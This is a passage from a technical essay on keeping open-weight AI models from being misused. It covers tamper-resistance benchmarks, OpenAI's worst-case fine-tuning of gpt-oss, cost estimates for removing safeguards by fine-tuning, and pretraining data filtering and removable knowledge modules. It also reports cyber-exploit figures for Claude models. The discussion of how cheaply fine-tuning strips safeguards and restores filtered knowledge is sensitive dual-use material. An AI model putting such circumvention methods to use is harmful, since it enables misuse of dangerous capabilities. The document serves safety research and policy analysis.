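For the model that resists until step 400, the product is $0.75\times0.60=0.45$ during the first four intervals. It falls to $0.30\times0.60=0.18$ by the end of the fifth, so its average over that interval is 0.315. The score is therefore $(4\times0.45+0.315)/5\approx0.42$. A test that measured only the beginning and end of the attack would rate this model the same as the one that stopped resisting early. The useless model has the lowest score, even though it is perfectly safe in the sense that it can only guess.

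Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models this way, and TAR came last. They report its score as 0.145 in their table but 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the dangerous questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the TAR model probably often failed to give a valid answer. This agrees with TamperBench's finding that TAR badly damages the model.

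The integral is much less reliable for ranking models that still work. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini ranked first with 0.358 and the small Qwen3 1.7B ranked second, though neither is listed as having a special defense. A small model can score well on safety because it never learned much biology, rather than because it resists attacks. Each test also used only 100 questions, so the difference between 0.321 for one defended Llama model and 0.316 for an undefended one is probably noise.

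A more basic problem is that the integral rewards delay. A model that resists for 400 steps gets twice the score of one that gives way quickly, but a patient attacker ends up with the same model either way. The delay matters only if 400 steps are a burden to the attacker.

### Testing gpt-oss without its safeguards

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and estimated how dangerous the model would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

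After fine-tuning, gpt-oss refused almost 0% of requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI then compared it with o3, one of its hosted models, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point better than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on outside tests by SecureBio and worse in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field.

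OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to the danger from existing open-weight models. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version generally did somewhat better than the other open models, but Wallace and colleagues hadn't given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Like the jailbreak severity scale, a comparison with existing models can miss danger that builds up over many releases, a problem that testing against the fixed High level avoids.

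Worst-case fine-tuning is more informative than a refusal rate because its conclusion doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving. But the result is only as reliable as the attack used in the test. OpenAI used its best training methods of 2025, and people will be able to attack the same weights with better methods for years. The test also can't justify releasing a model that is too dangerous to publish. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability as critical, so worst-case fine-tuning could hardly show that its weights were safe to release.

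Few developers publish such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the ten families of open-weight models released in 2025 that had been downloaded most by that October. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of harmful modification, and none mentioned training to resist it. Some developers may have done more than they documented. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, says that worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before release and that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of modifications.

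### The price of an attack

Even a safeguard that survives thousands of steps may be cheap to remove. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The forum essay puts the cost at about $200 for 10,000 steps on the most resistant models so far, which have around 7 billion parameters and whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Both figures are rough and cover only computing. Collecting suitable data may cost an attacker more, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle that is.

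Computing is also getting cheaper. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a safeguard must cost at least $B\,r^n$ to remove today to still cost at least $B$ after $n$ years. The essay considers two rates of decline, 1.4-fold a year from better hardware alone and 4.2-fold if algorithms also keep improving. For removal to still cost at least $10,000 in three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 today at the slower rate and about $740,000 at the faster one, roughly 140 and 3,700 times the essay's estimate for the best current safeguard.

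Attacks on much larger models should cost more per step, but it's unclear how many steps they would take. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so the number could fall. According to the essay, an extra $10,000 probably won't deter anyone who can pay to make a biological weapon in a laboratory. AI agents that can do machine-learning work are also reducing the expertise an attacker needs.

The best argument for safeguards that determined attackers can remove is that most people aren't determined attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, though it considers highly motivated attackers a concern. A safeguard that takes a week of skilled work to remove could stop someone acting on impulse, even if a professional could remove it easily. Safeguards can also delay misuse, for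 example while governments prepare better defenses against biological attacks.

This argument is weaker than it would be for a physical lock, because one person who removes a model's safeguards can upload the result for everyone. If 1,000 people download a model that cost $200 to modify, the cost is 20 cents each. People have already uploaded thousands of models modified to remove ordinary refusals. Someone who has restored a model's knowledge of biological weapons may be less inclined to publish it, and hosting sites can remove the copies they find, so added cost may deter more people from the most serious kinds of misuse. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because a single upload could be enough.

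### Whether to restrict open weights

If safeguards can't be made to last, a developer could keep the weights private. The main objection is that this may make AI less safe. Henderson and colleagues quote researchers who consider open access "critical" to work on AI safety, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time. For example, TAR's developers published the weights and code, which let Qi and colleagues show that its safeguard was weaker than reported. With a hosted model, outsiders would have needed the company's permission to do the same.

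Keeping weights private can also concentrate power in a few companies, and it doesn't guarantee safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that even heavily protected closed models can be jailbroken. One company withholding its weights also achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction that covers only some developers may delay misuse by less than a year.

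The research argument is strong for most models but doesn't require publishing all of them. TAR, TamperBench and the tamper-resistance integral all come from experiments on models with at most 70 billion parameters, and mostly 8 billion or fewer. Researchers could have done this work even if every developer had withheld its most dangerous model. They would lose the chance to study freely how the most capable models behave, but a developer can reduce that loss by giving selected researchers access to the weights. Attackers can also benefit from open access, because open-weight models can help them find flaws in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

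Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, to a limited group of users before the public. This fits the one clear inequality between publishing weights and withholding them, which is that a developer can do very little if it publishes and later finds it was wrong. If it withholds them and later decides it was too cautious, it can still publish, having lost some months of research and use.

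## Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by removing documents about a subject from the text on which the model first trains. This is called pretraining data filtering. A filtered model still learns nearly everything else, unlike Mini-Enedina, the model for beam calculations, which learned only one subject. An attacker has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to a filtered model, whereas fine-tuning an unlearned model mostly restores knowledge that is still in its weights.

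### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with the biology that the WMDP questions use as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their filter has four steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects and lists their key terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
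3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
4. The researchers drop every document that scores above a threshold.

A word search, which takes almost no computing, leaves only about one document in 12 for the classifier to process. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

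O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each learned from 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional text. They compared an unfiltered model with two kinds of filtering:

| | First 500 billion tokens | Last 50 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong filter | Keyword list alone, 8.42% of documents removed | Keyword list alone, 9.36% removed |
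| Weak filter | Keyword list alone, 8.42% removed | Keyword list and classifier, 4.96% removed |

The classifier therefore affected only the last stage of the weak filter, where it cleared nearly half of the documents that the keyword list had flagged. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. False positives matter less in filtering training data than in screening users' requests, because a model can learn most of what a wrongly deleted document contains from other documents.

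WMDP's multiple-choice questions are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, far above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second had the model rate each possible answer separately, without seeing the rest.

The filtered models scored at chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no overall loss from filtering. However, the researchers had trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, so they don't know how large a gap the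 same filter would leave in a much better model.

The most impressive result was how well the filtered models resisted fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been withheld, in about 10,000 steps, and the filtered models held up far better than those with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore biology knowledge to the filtered models, presumably because there was little to restore.

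Ten thousand steps is still cheap, given the previous section's estimate of about $200. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be the real obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Some of that money paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, but an attacker would want more dangerous material than WMDP contains.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the filtered models more resistant to relearning by training them on false biology text written by another AI model. This slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

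### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, but a user can put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but none of their defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

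O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is fair when one abstract answers the question, but less convincing when a capable model can search the web, read 50 papers and work out how their results fit together, because that work is a large part of what an expert contributes.

For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. A provider could filter dangerous biology out of the model and let approved virologists connect it to a restricted library. The provider would control access to the library and would not need a second model.

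### Finer filters and larger models

Dropping a whole document discards useful text when only a sentence or two is about the unwanted subject. An article on growing vegetables without soil, for example, may mention food poisoning once. But keeping such documents also carries a risk, because models can learn a subject from fragments. GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

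In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, a neighboring subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. The researchers then either left those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a blank placeholder.

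They measured the effect by the amount of training it wasted. Let $C(\ell)$ be the computing that ordinary, unfiltered training needs to bring the prediction error on medical text down to $\ell$. If the filtered model ends with an error of $\ell_f$ and the unfiltered model with $\ell_u$, the compute ratio is

$$r=\frac{C(\ell_f)}{C(\ell_u)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that filtering made no difference. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the ratio was about 1/30 when they removed whole documents and less than 1/7,000 when they replaced tokens with placeholders. The token-replacement model therefore predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. It scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, but no worse in other subjects.

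Rathi and Radford found that a model's ability to learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data depended on the filtering method. After the same refusal training, a model trained on text with medical tokens replaced by placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. A model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

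Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works, which it can do without the filtered documents. A large model has already learned that, so its further progress depends more on text about the subject itself.

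The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a few it finds with a search tool. They call for tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters. The companies that train such models disclose little about their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Some safety filters target material unrelated to dangerous skills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes filters for explicit content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

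Filtering can also be far less durable than *Deep Ignorance* suggests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical 20% of a training set and then fine-tuned the resulting models on medical papers. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues filtered biology articles out of Wikipedia and found that a much smaller model needed at least 85 million tokens.

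The results probably differ largely because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi's models had trained on educational web pages, so they could improve quickly on medical papers just by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. Wikipedia articles on biology are written like other Wikipedia articles, so a model training on them has mainly the biology to learn. O'Brien and colleagues asked specific questions, which a model can't do much to answer by knowing the style. If this is right, filtering is much better at keeping particular facts from a model than at preventing general familiarity with a field.

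Glarou and Jaggi's own method uses the documents that a filter removes. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. This raised the number of tokens needed for recovery about 20-fold, to 2.09 million, with little effect on general text, though performance on biology fell somewhat more than it did from filtering alone. One H100 could still train a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens in about a minute.

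### Models of proteins and genomes

Some biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences the way language models learn from text. They can predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Their developers often publish the weights and have used data filtering as their main safeguard. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

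Data filtering is hard to evaluate in a finished model because there is usually no unfiltered copy for comparison. One group of researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes excluded from its training data and improved some of its dual-use abilities, but they couldn't tell how good the model would have been without the filter.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved this by training both versions themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, an older protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. As with language models, filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

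One of their tests compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. The table shows how much the correlation rose between the smallest model and the largest:

| | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

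The filtered model improved about a third as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered one, even though its training data included no viral proteins. The same chemistry governs viral proteins and other proteins, so a model that gets better at proteins in general will also get somewhat better at viral ones.

Fine-tuning on the withheld kind of data restored nearly all of the performance lost to filtering, for less than $80 in computing for the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. But most of the relevant sequences are public, which removes the difficulty that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow attackers.

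Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. They found some support for controlling data: when they withheld only some families of viruses from training, performance fell mainly on those families. This suggests that a model can't easily make up for missing data on one family by training on others. Restricting data that is already public would be difficult, but governments and laboratories could restrict new data on the most dangerous viruses.

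These tests measured how well models predict viral proteins, not whether anyone could do harm with them. Vaccine designers also need good predictions for viral proteins, so withholding the data hinders legitimate research in a way that the tests on other proteins don't measure.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering the training data withholds the same knowledge from every user. A company that wants one model for the public and another for approved virologists would have to train twice, which is extremely expensive for a leading model. Several groups have tried to get both models from a single training run by steering chosen knowledge into a part of the network that they can later remove.

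The idea goes back to *Gradient Routing* (2024). A gradient is the set of small changes to the weights that training calculates from each example, and gradient routing controls which weights each example can change. The researchers directed what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from 20 virology-related words into a small set of internal units. They then removed those units and retrained the model on some virology text. Its prediction error was still 0.182 higher than normal on text related to dangerous biology, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text.

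Shilov and colleagues refined the method and used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia:

1. They reserve a small part of each layer for biology.
2. When the model trains on an article labeled as biology, only the reserved part changes.
3. For a sample of other articles, they switch the reserved part off, so that the model learns to work without it.
4. On all remaining articles, the whole model trains normally.
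5. When training ends, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The model needed 5% or 6% more computing (the paper gives both figures) to reach the same quality on general subjects. In return, it lost more biology knowledge than either of two filtered models and resisted fine-tuning about as well as they did.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize in biology, an unlabeled biology article tends to change that part more than the rest. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, from which they wanted to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they removed the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The share that leaked into the rest of the model was therefore

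$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

Roland and colleagues built a version with several removable modules, called GRAM. Each layer has a core $E_1$, which is always on, and a smaller module $E_i$ for each restricted subject. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is what enters the layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

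where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Their main model had 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Four switches give 16 combinations, so a provider could turn on virology for a vaccine laboratory and cybersecurity for a bank. A developer that wanted to publish the weights could delete the modules first.

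GRAM took no more computing to train than one ordinary model. Filtering took five times as much because each of the five versions the researchers compared needed its own training run. An active module adds at most 10% to the parameters in the part of each layer that GRAM changes. The GRAM model performed close to an ordinary model on general text and about as poorly as a filtered model on the restricted subjects. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the data, the compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. GRAM was clearly better, but a model with a ratio of 0.60 has still learned a great deal about the subject.

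The fine-tuning test also simulated a weak attacker, with about half a million tokens for each subject. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker could partly restore the knowledge. They haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the same principle to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. It added removable parts to already pretrained models and used them to isolate unwanted behaviors, so it doesn't establish that dangerous knowledge can be isolated in models of that size.

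Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a restricted ability overlaps too much with a wanted one. Their cybersecurity results leave this question open because the module learned from security research papers, and the test measured only how well the model predicted more such papers. It did not measure whether the model could find bugs, which a programmer can do without having read any of those papers.

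### Skills that come with general ability

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and says it avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous version, Opus 4.8. Unlike filtering, this let the model read about security during pretraining, but Anthropic didn't give it practice at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the two models with Mythos 5, all without their safeguards:

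| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source programs in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits for those programs | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for Firefox, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for the engine that runs code in Chrome | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Anthropic attributes Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 to the model being more capable in general. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that the company says it deliberately trained Opus 5 in a way that leaves it behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

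That is possible, but the table doesn't prove it. Mythos 5 is also the more capable model overall, and there is no version of Opus 5 with cyber training to compare. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is more informative, because Anthropic avoided cyber training for both. The share of attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit still rose from 9% to 52%. Avoiding the training may have delayed this skill, but it didn't stop it from improving.

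The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave an early version of Opus 5 simulated company networks to attack and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. The early version took over one network completely in eight of ten attempts. The networks contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker could probably make substantial progress without the kind of exploit that Opus 5 has difficulty writing.

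Anthropic had earlier tried a more active approach with Opus 4.7, experimenting during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities without reducing its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was less capable in cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, the most powerful Claude model at the time, but it was also less capable in general, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the experiments achieved.

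The biology in *Deep Ignorance* is easier to withhold than the skill of finding software flaws, because much of it consists of specific facts. A model can learn which mutations appeared in a certain bird flu experiment only by reading about them, and only a few documents contain that information. Finding a flaw in a program mostly means working out what the code will do with input that its author didn't expect. A model learns to do that from ordinary programming and debugging, and it can then apply the skill to a program that nobody has written about. The skill isn't confined to a small set of documents that a filter could remove.

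O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. In some studies, filtering out toxic text made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs to see some bad behavior to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier marks text about medicine, though ideally it would mark any text that makes the model better at medicine, some of which may not mention medicine at all.

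Most dangerous projects need both facts and skills, and the balance changes as models improve. A stronger model may be able to derive an answer, or know where to look for it, when a weaker model would need to have read it in training. In biology, the model behind Fable 5 has already done well at part of a virus design task without being trained for it. Filtering the training data can still make a model less useful for a project that depends on obscure facts, especially if the model can't search for them. But to keep a model from learning to find software flaws, a developer would have to filter out so much programming material that the model would also be bad at writing software.
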